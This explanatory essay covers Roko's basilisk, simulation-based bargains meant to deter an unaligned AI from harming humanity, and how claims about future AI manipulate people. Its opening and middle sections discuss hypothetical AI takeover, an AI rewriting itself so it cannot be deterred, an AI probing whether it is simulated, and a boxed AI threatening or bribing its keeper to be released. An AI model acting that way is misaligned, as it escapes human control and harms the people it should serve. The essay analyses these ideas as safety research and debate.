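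Nelson's choice of a calculation as the AI's goal is convenient, because a calculation finished inside a simulation is still finished. The AI therefore has something to lose whether or not it is in a simulation. Suppose it has a 99% chance of finishing if it uses up the Earth and a 98% chance if it doesn't. It should leave the Earth alone if the chance that it is in a simulation is above about 1%. An AI that wants real paperclips is harder to deter, because it may think simulated paperclips are worthless and so lose nothing when someone turns off the simulation. Nelson's plan was also a threat, and an AI might protect itself by rewriting its program, before it looked at the outside world, so that it could never take the threat into account.

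In *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how much computing power later civilizations could have using only mechanisms that people already understood. He argued that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilizations like ours reach that level of computing power, almost none of those that reach it simulate people like their ancestors, or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

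In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed "anthropic capture" as a way to control an AI. According to the EA Forum, such an AI thinks it might be in a simulation, so it tries to act in ways its simulators would reward. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* lists this method alongside keeping the AI in a box and limiting its abilities.

Casper gives two reasons why it might not work for long. An AI with insatiable goals could think it was probably in a simulation and still act as if it weren't, because it could achieve so much more in a real universe. An AI might also gradually stop believing in simulators if none ever intervened. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* tries to make the belief harder to lose. It tells the AI that it is probably in a simulation designed to test whether it is kind to humans, and that the simulation has an unknown number of levels, so an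 AI that broke out of one level could never be sure it had reached the last.

Matolcsi's proposal addresses both of Casper's problems by requiring very little of the AI, and requiring it early. If humanity builds a safe superintelligence and settles much of the universe, it then simulates many civilizations that are about to build advanced AI. In some of these simulations, a dangerous AI takes over. To earn a reward, that AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, and rewrite itself so that it will never harm people and will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the real universe. If it harms people or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, the simulators stop it, and it can expect at most a server to run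 on.

An AI that takes over in the original world faces the same choice and can't tell whether it is in a simulation. Once it has rewritten itself to spare the people on Earth, it can conquer everything except the Earth. As it does so, it will become more confident that it isn't being simulated, but by then it can no longer harm those people.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, people in worlds where things went well use some of their resources to save people in worlds where they didn't. Despite the title, this doesn't rely on a trick. The simulators can let the AI take over in the simulation and watch what it does, so they avoid the problem of the engineer with the boxed paperclip maker, who couldn't tell from its program what it would do.

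### What ten planets can buy

Suppose the AI values every planet equally, and let *s* be the chance that it is in one of these simulations and not in the original world. Sparing the Earth gains it 10 planets with probability *s* and loses it one planet with probability 1 − *s*. Sparing the Earth is better when

10*s* > 1 − *s*,

which means *s* > 1/11, or about 9%. The AI can think that it is probably in the original world and still do better by leaving people alone. The threshold changes with what the AI gives up and what the simulators pay:

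| Planets the AI gives up | Planets the simulators pay | Chance of being simulated must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 91% |

Matolcsi would give two planets to an AI that killed many people but left some alive and free. He would give 20 planets to an AI that spared everyone and also improved life on Earth in ways its inhabitants didn't mind.

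The AI might give up far more than a planet by sparing people. The fastest way to expand could be to turn the whole Earth into factories, so leaving it alone would delay the expansion. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach. An AI that cared about galaxies would not accept that loss in exchange for 10 planets, but it is only about one part in 5 billion of the galaxies the AI could reach. Even if aliens are expanding toward it, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million. If the simulators gave one part in 10 million of what they had, they would be offering ten times that loss, and the threshold would be 1/11 again.

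The bargain does little to protect people during the takeover. Matolcsi would deduct part of the reward for each death, but an AI racing its rivals for a whole universe might kill millions to improve its chances slightly. He also doubts that the simulators could reward an AI with atrocious goals, since giving it 10 planets might itself be a crime.

An AI that wants only to survive, or to finish a limited task, would be easier to bargain with. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values. He would give it a 50% chance of survival if it merely spared people, and at most a 25% chance if it harmed them needlessly.

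### Are there enough worlds where humanity succeeds?

The chance that an AI is in a simulation depends on how often humanity succeeds. Let *p* be the share of worlds in which it does, and suppose that people in each of those worlds run *n* simulations. For every 1 − *p* AIs that really take over, there are *pn* simulated ones. The AI should spare the Earth when 10*pn* > 1 − *p*. Since 10*n* is the total number of planets that each successful world pays, that total has to exceed (1 − *p*)/*p*:

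- if humanity succeeds in 10% of worlds, each successful world must pay more than 9 planets;
- if it succeeds in 1%, more than 99;
- if it succeeds in one in a billion, about a billion.

A civilization that had settled much of the universe could easily afford even the last of these.

Paying 10 planets in each of a million simulations has the same effect as paying 10 million planets in one. Soares and Oliver Habryka therefore think the number of simulations is a distraction. An AI that followed LDT would consider only the total payment and treat the arrangement as acausal trade between worlds. Matolcsi agrees about that kind of AI, but he would still run many simulations because the first AI to take over might be closer to following CDT, and would have to think it was probably in a simulation.

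Soares's main objection is that *p* could be far too small. Believing that humanity has a 20% chance of success is different from believing that it succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from here. Someone may think a huge number has a 20% chance of being prime, but it is prime in every branch or in none. If humanity is bound to fail for reasons nobody has discovered yet, it might succeed only in branches where a long series of quantum accidents went in its favor. With 75 accidents, each with a 50% chance, the share of successful branches is 1 in 2⁷⁵, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³. The survivors would then have to give up about 4 × 10²² stars to save one, which Soares thinks is about all they would have.

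Matolcsi replies that the count needn't start from the present. The AI only has to believe that some civilization fairly similar to ours succeeded and made the same offer, and that civilization could have diverged from ours 200 years ago. Soares answers that this makes the survivors responsible for more people. If the group includes only civilizations nearly identical to ours, almost all of them died when we did. If it includes every species that ever evolved, it has many survivors but also a vast number of failed worlds that need help. Matolcsi thinks that only the ratio of successful worlds to failed ones matters, and the formula supports this. But Soares is right that nobody knows the ratio, and that we can infer little about it from uncertainty about our own prospects.

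A May 2025 post on LessWrong discussed whether civilizations that can rescue each other should randomize their choices. Randomizing could help with this objection. Suppose ten safety plans look equally promising and only one would work. If everyone in every branch chooses by the same reasoning, the branches all succeed or all fail. If they choose with a quantum random number, about a tenth of the branches succeed, and each of those can save nine failed branches by giving up a little over nine planets. This assumes that one of the plans works, which Soares might well deny.

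Soares also doubts that the survivors could guess what to offer. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors wouldn't know which had killed their counterparts. In a simulation, they can find out by examining the AI that took over. Even in a trade without simulations, the variety of goals doesn't change how much the survivors must give. Suppose there are 100 successful worlds and 1,000 failed ones, with 100 kinds of AI that each rule ten of the failed worlds. The paperclip AIs give up ten planets in total by sparing people. If every successful world divides what it gives equally among the 100 kinds, the paperclip AIs receive as much in total as one successful world gives. So each successful world must give more than ten planets, the same as if every AI had wanted paperclips.

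### Would the survivors pay?

Soares's third objection is that the survivors may have better uses for their planets. He suspects that one large universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, because people can have more fun together than apart. People who care only about the total amount of good in all the worlds would then turn down the deal, since it gives up 10 planets to save one. Matolcsi replies that plenty of people would gladly give up a few planets to save the Earth somewhere else, and that a small minority could provide all the planets needed. He adds that a future in which nobody was free to do this doesn't sound very glorious to him.

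Like the hitchhiker at the cash machine, the survivors have already been lucky, and keeping the bargain won't make them any safer. Matolcsi expects that in a million years, with all his friends alive and well, he might decide the bargain was a waste, so he wants to commit to it now.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory and no longer fully endorses it, answers that nobody today can make such a commitment, because nothing we do now would bind the people or minds that come after us. He compares Matolcsi to a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, a vow the adult will ignore. Matolcsi thinks the adult might keep the promise if it took only a hundred-millionth of his fortune. Dai isn't convinced, because a rich person today hardly misses a little money, while future utilitarians may value every last planet.

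Turchin points out that an AI also wouldn't know whether the survivors would keep the bargain, and might put the chance at 50%. If humanity succeeds in 10% of worlds, the survivors in those worlds would have to offer more than 18 planets instead of 9. If the chance of their keeping the bargain was only 1%, they would have to offer more than 900. So Dai's point greatly weakens the proposal only if the survivors are very unlikely to keep the bargain. Matolcsi hopes that writing about the idea has made them seem more likely to keep it, because an AI that reads his post will know that at least some people wanted to go through with it.

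Buck Shlegeris advises against committing to the scheme, even if that were possible. Because acausal trade might turn out to be very dangerous, he would commit only to thinking about it carefully once advanced AI exists, and to doing it if it still seems good. Matolcsi accepts that a blanket promise would be unwise while nobody knows how to handle blackmail, but he worries that if he promises only to think carefully, his future self will find reasons not to follow through. He suggests promising to carry out the bargain unless serious new drawbacks appear. Shlegeris's advice seems better, since people know so little about this kind of bargaining, and an AI could still accept if it expected a fairly good chance that humans would keep their side.

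The simulations could also do harm, since they might contain billions of people living through an AI takeover. Matolcsi would prefer to fill them with actors or with human figures that feel nothing. If that would reveal that they were simulations, he would give everyone in them an afterlife good enough to make them glad to have lived.

### Other simulators

Lucius Bushnaq writes under Matolcsi's post that an AI that had conquered the universe could also run simulations of young AIs, to reassure its past self that it could safely ignore the humans' offer. If the AI is much more likely to win than humanity is, it needs far fewer simulations to have the same effect. Elga worried about the same kind of contest, with brains instead of AIs.

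But simulations that offer no reward wouldn't change the AI's decision. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be in the original world or in a simulation run by humans. It then learns of 98 more simulations, in which it gets nothing whatever it does. The chances that it is in the original world and that it is in the humans' simulation each fall from 50% to 1%, so the 10 planets still outweigh the one. To change the result, the conqueror would have to reward young AIs for refusing to spare people. Matolcsi doubts that the conqueror would offer more than humanity, because people may give up many planets to save the Earth, while an AI that values planets equally wouldn't give up more than the Earth is worth to it.

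Other simulators might have no connection to humanity or its enemies. An AI that could imagine thousands of them might give up trying to please any. Matolcsi thinks this is unlikely, because the descendants of a civilization like ours have an obvious reason to simulate it.

An AI that tries to please its simulators is also open to manipulation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes how a hostile future superintelligence could influence an AI that only makes predictions by simulating it many times. If the predictor thinks its data may come from such a simulation, it might predict whatever the superintelligence wants. Even an innocent question could lead it to suspect a simulation. For example, the question might ask it to assume a lucky result from a random number generator, and such a result is easy to arrange in a simulation. The predictor might never consider that it could be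 in a simulation, since doing so wouldn't improve its performance in training. It might also ignore such simulators on the principle of not giving in to blackmail. That principle wouldn't rule out Matolcsi's offer, which he designed to leave the simulated AI better off than if nobody had created it.

More recent work explores other uses of simulations. In April 2025, a LessWrong post proposed "karma tests" as a reason for strong agents to protect weak ones. Another post, in February 2026, examined whether reward-seeking AIs would respond to distant incentives. If so, they might respond to anyone who could plausibly offer a reward later, including people with much worse aims than Matolcsi's.

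If an AI should suspect that it is in a simulation, people should too. Matolcsi thinks there is a good chance that we are in one, but he can't find much that we should do differently. A simulation like his would test the AI, not us.

*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) would directly give AIs the belief that they live in a simulation, as part of a worldview called Simulation Theology. On this view, humanity's development is the purpose of the simulation, and harming people makes it more likely that whoever runs it will end it. The AI can't tell how much harm would be too much, so it can't treat any harm as safe. It also has no reason to resist shutdown, because the simulation will continue without it.

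The framework acknowledges that the deterrent is only as strong as the AI's belief in it. Matolcsi gives an AI some evidence that people will run simulations by saying that he wants to run them himself. But an AI trained in Simulation Theology might ask where its belief came from and learn that its developers had chosen the belief for its effects.

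## Manipulation of living people by claims about a future AI

Simulation Theology relies on developers giving an AI a belief because of how that belief would make it behave. A claim about a future AI can affect people in much the same way. The woman who gave away her savings in a panic over the basilisk was responding to something she had read, not to anything an AI would do. This is ordinary causal influence, and it requires only that someone believe the conclusion of Roko's argument, even if all five of its premises are false.

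### Leaving a dollar for an imaginary predictor

In experiments with 1,305 participants, Naito and Shirado found that people will give up money because they think an AI has predicted their choice (*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, 2026). In their version of Newcomb's problem, one box held $1 and the other held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told some players that an AI's prediction had determined what was in the second box, and told others that a random device had. No AI actually made any predictions. In the largest experiment, with 601 people, 42% to 45% of the players told about the AI gave up the dollar, compared with about 15% of those told about the random device.

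The players' choices could not affect the second box, so those who left the dollar lost it. Even a follower of EDT would leave the dollar only if they thought the AI was right more than two-thirds of the time, because if it is right with probability *p*, taking one box is worth 3*p* dollars on average and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − *p*). Players who heard about the AI guessed, on average, that it was right about 62% or 63% of the time, and those who left the dollar were not clearly more confident than those who took it. Many who left the dollar seem to have deferred to the AI more than their own estimate of its accuracy could justify.

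Players who knew more about AI were more likely to leave the dollar, so ignorance about AI doesn't explain that choice. In another experiment, the supposed AI predicted in all five rounds that the player would take both boxes, but 31% of players still took only one in the last round. Predictions by humans can also have this effect. In hypothetical scenarios such as a job interview, a human expert's prediction changed people's choices somewhat more than an AI's did.

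These players risked a dollar and nobody threatened them, so their choices are weak evidence of how many people would give away their savings out of fear of an AI that doesn't exist yet.

### Who gains

A future AI can't collect anything today, so the money or effort goes to whoever asks on its behalf. After Dinner Conversation's *The Machine* discusses a short story in which a man writes to a friend asking for $3,000 to help build a superintelligent AI and warns that the AI might one day punish a refusal. One of the three podcast hosts said he would pay. The hosts also guessed that if somebody sent 1,000 such letters asking for $100, more than a few people would pay.

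Suppose someone threatens 1,000 people with punishment by a future AI unless they each send him $100. If 20 people pay, he collects $2,000. He doesn't have to believe in the AI, and he loses nothing when the other 980 refuse, because he never has to punish them. Roko's AI, by contrast, had to weigh what it would lose by carrying out its threats.

The letter is fiction, and the articles that call the basilisk a fundraising argument don't name anyone who used it to raise money. Examples of people using it to get attention are easier to find. 24sata's *Uznemirujući misaoni eksperiment oko AI-ja*, a Croatian news feature, tells readers they have become targets just by reading it. In 2018 the singer Grimes released a song with a press statement joking that future AI overlords would be less likely to delete the offspring of anyone who listened.

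If a group's members believe that only their leader understands what a future AI wants, the leader can decide what counts as helping it and keep asking for more, since the members can't check with the AI. Recruiters can also promise early supporters a privileged place in the AI's world. Elmore writes in *Holly's basilisk* that, while campaigning for a pause in AI development, she has met people who fear exclusion from the elite of a superintelligent future, or even torture for not having hastened it. They have no comparable fear about a future in which the world stops developing AI.

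An AI that already exists could make such claims too. A commenter under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* suggests that an AI confined to a computer might threaten to simulate and torture its keeper unless she released it. Another adds that it might instead offer to protect her from the basilisk. Either way, it would influence her through what it told her, as a human con artist would.

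### The deletion and the ban

Roko's post reported that one person had had nightmares. Yudkowsky replied with an angry comment, partly in capital letters, in which he called Roko an idiot. He then deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject from LessWrong. He wrote at the time that he didn't want to give people nightmares or to have anyone give distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail.

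The ban lasted about five years and made the idea famous. Within months, someone added the story to RationalWiki and inferred from Yudkowsky's reaction that LessWrong's users believed the argument. Most users who commented had rejected it, but the ban kept them from explaining why on LessWrong, so RationalWiki remained the main source for years. In 2014, Slate published an article called "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

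Yudkowsky gave a fuller account on Reddit that year. He said he had never thought Roko was right that an AI following CEV would torture people. He was shocked that Roko believed he had found an idea that would lead future AIs to torture anyone who thought about it, and had promptly posted it on the internet. Yudkowsky also feared that some variant might work even though Roko's version didn't. Since he could see no way for anyone to benefit from learning the idea, he saw no reason to leave the post up.

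RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky calling his removal of Roko's post "a huge mistake" and saying that if he had expected a particular design to torture people, he would just have built a different AI. A commenter under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* suspects that he wanted the publicity, but others there reply that the site carried no advertising and that all the publicity was bad. It seems more likely that he removed the post out of anger than as a scheme to get attention.

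### Was it a good way to handle an information hazard?

Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information. Instructions for making nerve gas are hazardous because some readers might use them against other people. Roko's basilisk is supposed to harm its own readers, like the image in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT" that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. If its argument is unsound, the basilisk isn't an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, but it can still harm readers, for example by keeping them awake at night.

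Deleting the post was a reasonable way to spare people distress, since it took only a moment and readers lost nothing they needed. It was much less useful as protection against a future AI, because nobody who read the post knew enough about the AI for its real policy to affect what they did.

The angry comment did more damage than the deletion, because people go looking for an idea when the founder of a site shouts that it is too dangerous to discuss. The ban then made it harder for frightened readers to find out what was wrong with the argument, since they couldn't ask on the site where people were most likely to know.

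In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger argues that Yudkowsky's response to Roko was a mistake whether or not Roko's argument could be repaired. If it could be, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public. Otherwise, continuing to ban discussion of it was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards.

As one of Bensinger's commenters points out, we hear about censorship mainly when it fails, so this case doesn't show that it usually does. He says that Reddit moderators often remove comments without telling anyone, and that one forum's software deleted every post about Tesla for over a year before users noticed. Deleting Roko's post quietly and messaging him privately might have worked, at least if few people had read it. Once many had, a short, calm explanation of the argument's main flaw would probably have been better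 than silence.

Yudkowsky also said that there were other obstacles to the basilisk, but out of caution he did not disclose them. This could reassure readers who trusted him, but an anxious reader might suspect that he was only trying to calm people down. If a hazard exists mainly because people believe in it, publishing a good objection is usually safer than withholding it.

### Evidence of distress

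Roko's report was about one person. 24sata describes anxiety, insomnia and deep existential fear among some members of the community, but doesn't say how many. A commenter under Bensinger's article, who seems to have known something about the most upset person, describes him as prone to anxiety and obsession.

Gwern, a prominent LessWrong user, wrote that only a few users seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders claimed to know all about the people affected without knowing any of them. His impression is useful because he knew the site well, but he may have missed people who were frightened and kept quiet, particularly while discussion was banned. Nobody appears to have published a survey of how common this kind of distress is.

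A more direct account comes from a LessWrong user called Horosphere, who says they would not contribute to AI alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, even if they could, "because of the basilisk". They had once used causal decision theory to dismiss the idea, though they still felt some unease, and it began to make sense to them when they learned about functional decision theory. They wrote that they would like a proof that the threat can't work, and that nobody had even given them a very powerful counterargument. When another user asked whether the basilisk was affecting anyone, they answered that some people were trying to appease it, and that their own post about it could be seen as an attempt to do so.

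The best-known case involves Ziz LaSota, who had belonged to the rationalist community that grew up around LessWrong. Beam (2025) reported in the New York Times article *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing* that LaSota and her followers, known as the Zizians, were in jail and that six people were dead. Al-Sibai reported in *AI Safety Advocate Linked to Multiple Murders* that her followers had allegedly killed a Border Patrol agent. LaSota has said she did nothing wrong.

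The Times quoted a passage about the basilisk from LaSota's blog. She had come to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe. This is nearly the opposite of Roko's threat, because LaSota feared punishment for trying to help. Horosphere's fear also discourages safety work. People who believe in such threats disagree about what the AI demands, as we would expect if they are imagining different AIs.

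Some news outlets attributed the violence to Roko's basilisk. Futurism's tag page for the topic includes a headline about a "Roko's Basilisk Murder Cult". But the group had many unusual ideas. Longreads' *The Delirious Violent Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025), which introduces a long Wired article, lists the basilisk alongside timeless decision theory and "vegan anarchotranshumanism". The Nation (2025) instead attributes members' radicalization to Discord and internet forums where people shared fan fiction that also served as propaganda. Anna Salamon, who directed the Center for Applied Rationality, told the Times that believing AI will bring either utopia or extinction already goes some way toward the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

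LaSota's blog is good evidence that the idea troubled her, but not that it made anyone violent. Her version of the threat would have been a reason to stop trying to save the world, not to attack people. Nearly everyone who has read about the basilisk has hurt nobody, so the idea can't be enough by itself to cause violence. It might still have contributed by adding to her fear or by making ordinary moral limits seem less important. To test this, a researcher would have to compare people who had encountered the idea with similar people who hadn't, and there are far too few violent cases for that.

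### If people did the punishing

The threat becomes more realistic if living people carry it out. Elmore imagines a disaster that kills many people but leaves enough survivors to stop AI development. She expects the public to put those responsible on trial, and suggests calling this "Holly's basilisk". It would threaten the people who built AI rather than those who refused to help.

This argument avoids most of the problems with Roko's. The survivors would have ordinary reasons to punish the builders, such as anger, a sense of justice and a wish to deter the next project. An engineer deciding today whether to work at an AI company can also judge how people would react, because she knows how courts work and how the public has treated those it blamed for earlier disasters. She can also ask campaigners what they would demand.

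Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of a disaster of this kind, and that it would give her a 50% chance of going to prison if she had taken the job and none if she hadn't. Taking the job then gives her a 5% chance of prison, so she should turn it down if prison would be more than 20 times as bad for her as missing out on the job. Many people would say it would be.

But the threat works only if people survive the disaster. If she expects AI either to go well or to kill everyone, she won't expect a trial. Building a superintelligence also might not have been a crime when the defendants did it. Elmore admits this, and replies that defendants at the Nuremberg trials made a similar objection. But the Allies held those trials after defeating Germany, whereas AI builders would mostly face courts in countries whose governments had allowed their work. Ordinary negligence claims seem more likely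 than trials like those at Nuremberg.

A threat of trials could also make companies less honest. Elmore says they have been writing their own prosecution by talking about the dangers of AI while continuing to build it. If prosecutors would use such statements against them, their lawyers will advise them to say less. An engineer who has already worked on AI for years might also think it is too late to save herself by stopping. One of Elmore's readers would address this by letting AI leaders go unpunished if they pause in time and demanding an international tribunal if they don't. That gives them a reason to stop, though one reader can't promise leniency on everyone's behalf.

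Elmore's argument is closer to a forecast than to a threat, since she expects the public to want punishment whether or not the prospect of it deters anyone. Her argument doesn't make Roko's AI more likely to punish people. People could also enforce something like Roko's original demand themselves. If a group of believers shunned every member who gave too little, the punishment would be real, and members would have good reason to fear each other rather than the AI.

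### Judgment day and inevitability

Singler reads the basilisk as implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form even among people who don't think of themselves as religious. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as an eschatological thought experiment, one about the end of the world as we know it. The basilisk resembles religion in that a being of enormous power judges people by what they did before it arrived, and holds those who have heard of it to a higher standard than those who haven't.

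Comparing the argument to a religious doctrine helps explain why the idea spreads and why it frightens people who have never studied decision theory. The comparison fits LaSota's fear of endless torture better than it fits LessWrong as a whole, where most people rejected the argument. It doesn't establish whether the argument is sound, since an argument can resemble a religious doctrine and still have true premises.

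Other critics object to what the idea encourages people to believe about the future. Kwiatkowski, in *Punished by the Future*, calls it a dark mirror of Silicon Valley's utopian hopes, in which online communities make a ritual of surrendering human agency to an algorithm. In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), Albert Burneko argues that the basilisk works mainly by presenting the future as already settled, so that people react to it instead of deciding what it should be. Burneko thinks that AI developers who warn of extinction mostly want the public to stop asking whether to build AI and ask only how.

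Like many others, Burneko mistakenly presents the basilisk as a reason to help, when Roko wanted people to build something else. His evidence about what AI developers want is also thin. He starts from posts by two engineers and concedes that one of them quit his job. But his complaint applies well to the version of the story most people hear. Someone who uses the threat to raise money has to claim both that the AI is so certain to come that resistance is pointless and that it needs the listener's help. If the AI will arrive on the same day whatever the listener does, it gains nothing from her donation. If her donation matters, her refusal might too, and people who refuse together might prevent the AI altogether.

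### Deciding once

A person can decide never to do something just because someone says that a future AI will reward or punish her. The formal case for refusing threats depends on whether the AI takes such policies into account, which nobody can check. The case for refusing is much simpler when living people make the claims, because they notice whether the claims work. A fundraiser will stop sending letters if nobody answers them, but if someone pays him once, he will probably write to her again and may sell her name to others.

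A settled policy of ignoring such claims is better than judging each one as it comes, because the person making the claim can always describe a worse punishment, as in Pascal's mugging. Anyone with a vivid imagination could repeatedly get money from a person who paid whenever the story was terrible enough. People don't need to prove that every such story is false before ignoring it, just as they don't with chain letters.

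She gives up little by following the policy. She can still give money to AI safety research because she wants to prevent a disaster, or refuse to work on AI because she thinks it is dangerous. She can also act on claims she can check about living people and institutions, such as a company's binding commitment to share its profits or a new law that makes reckless development a crime. When considering an action, she can ask whether she would still think it worthwhile if the AI were going to ignore her completely.

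Deciding not to act on a fear doesn't always make it go away. Horosphere became more worried after learning more decision theory, so further reading may not help everyone. Someone losing sleep over the basilisk would probably do better to talk to a friend, doctor or therapist than to look for another counterargument.
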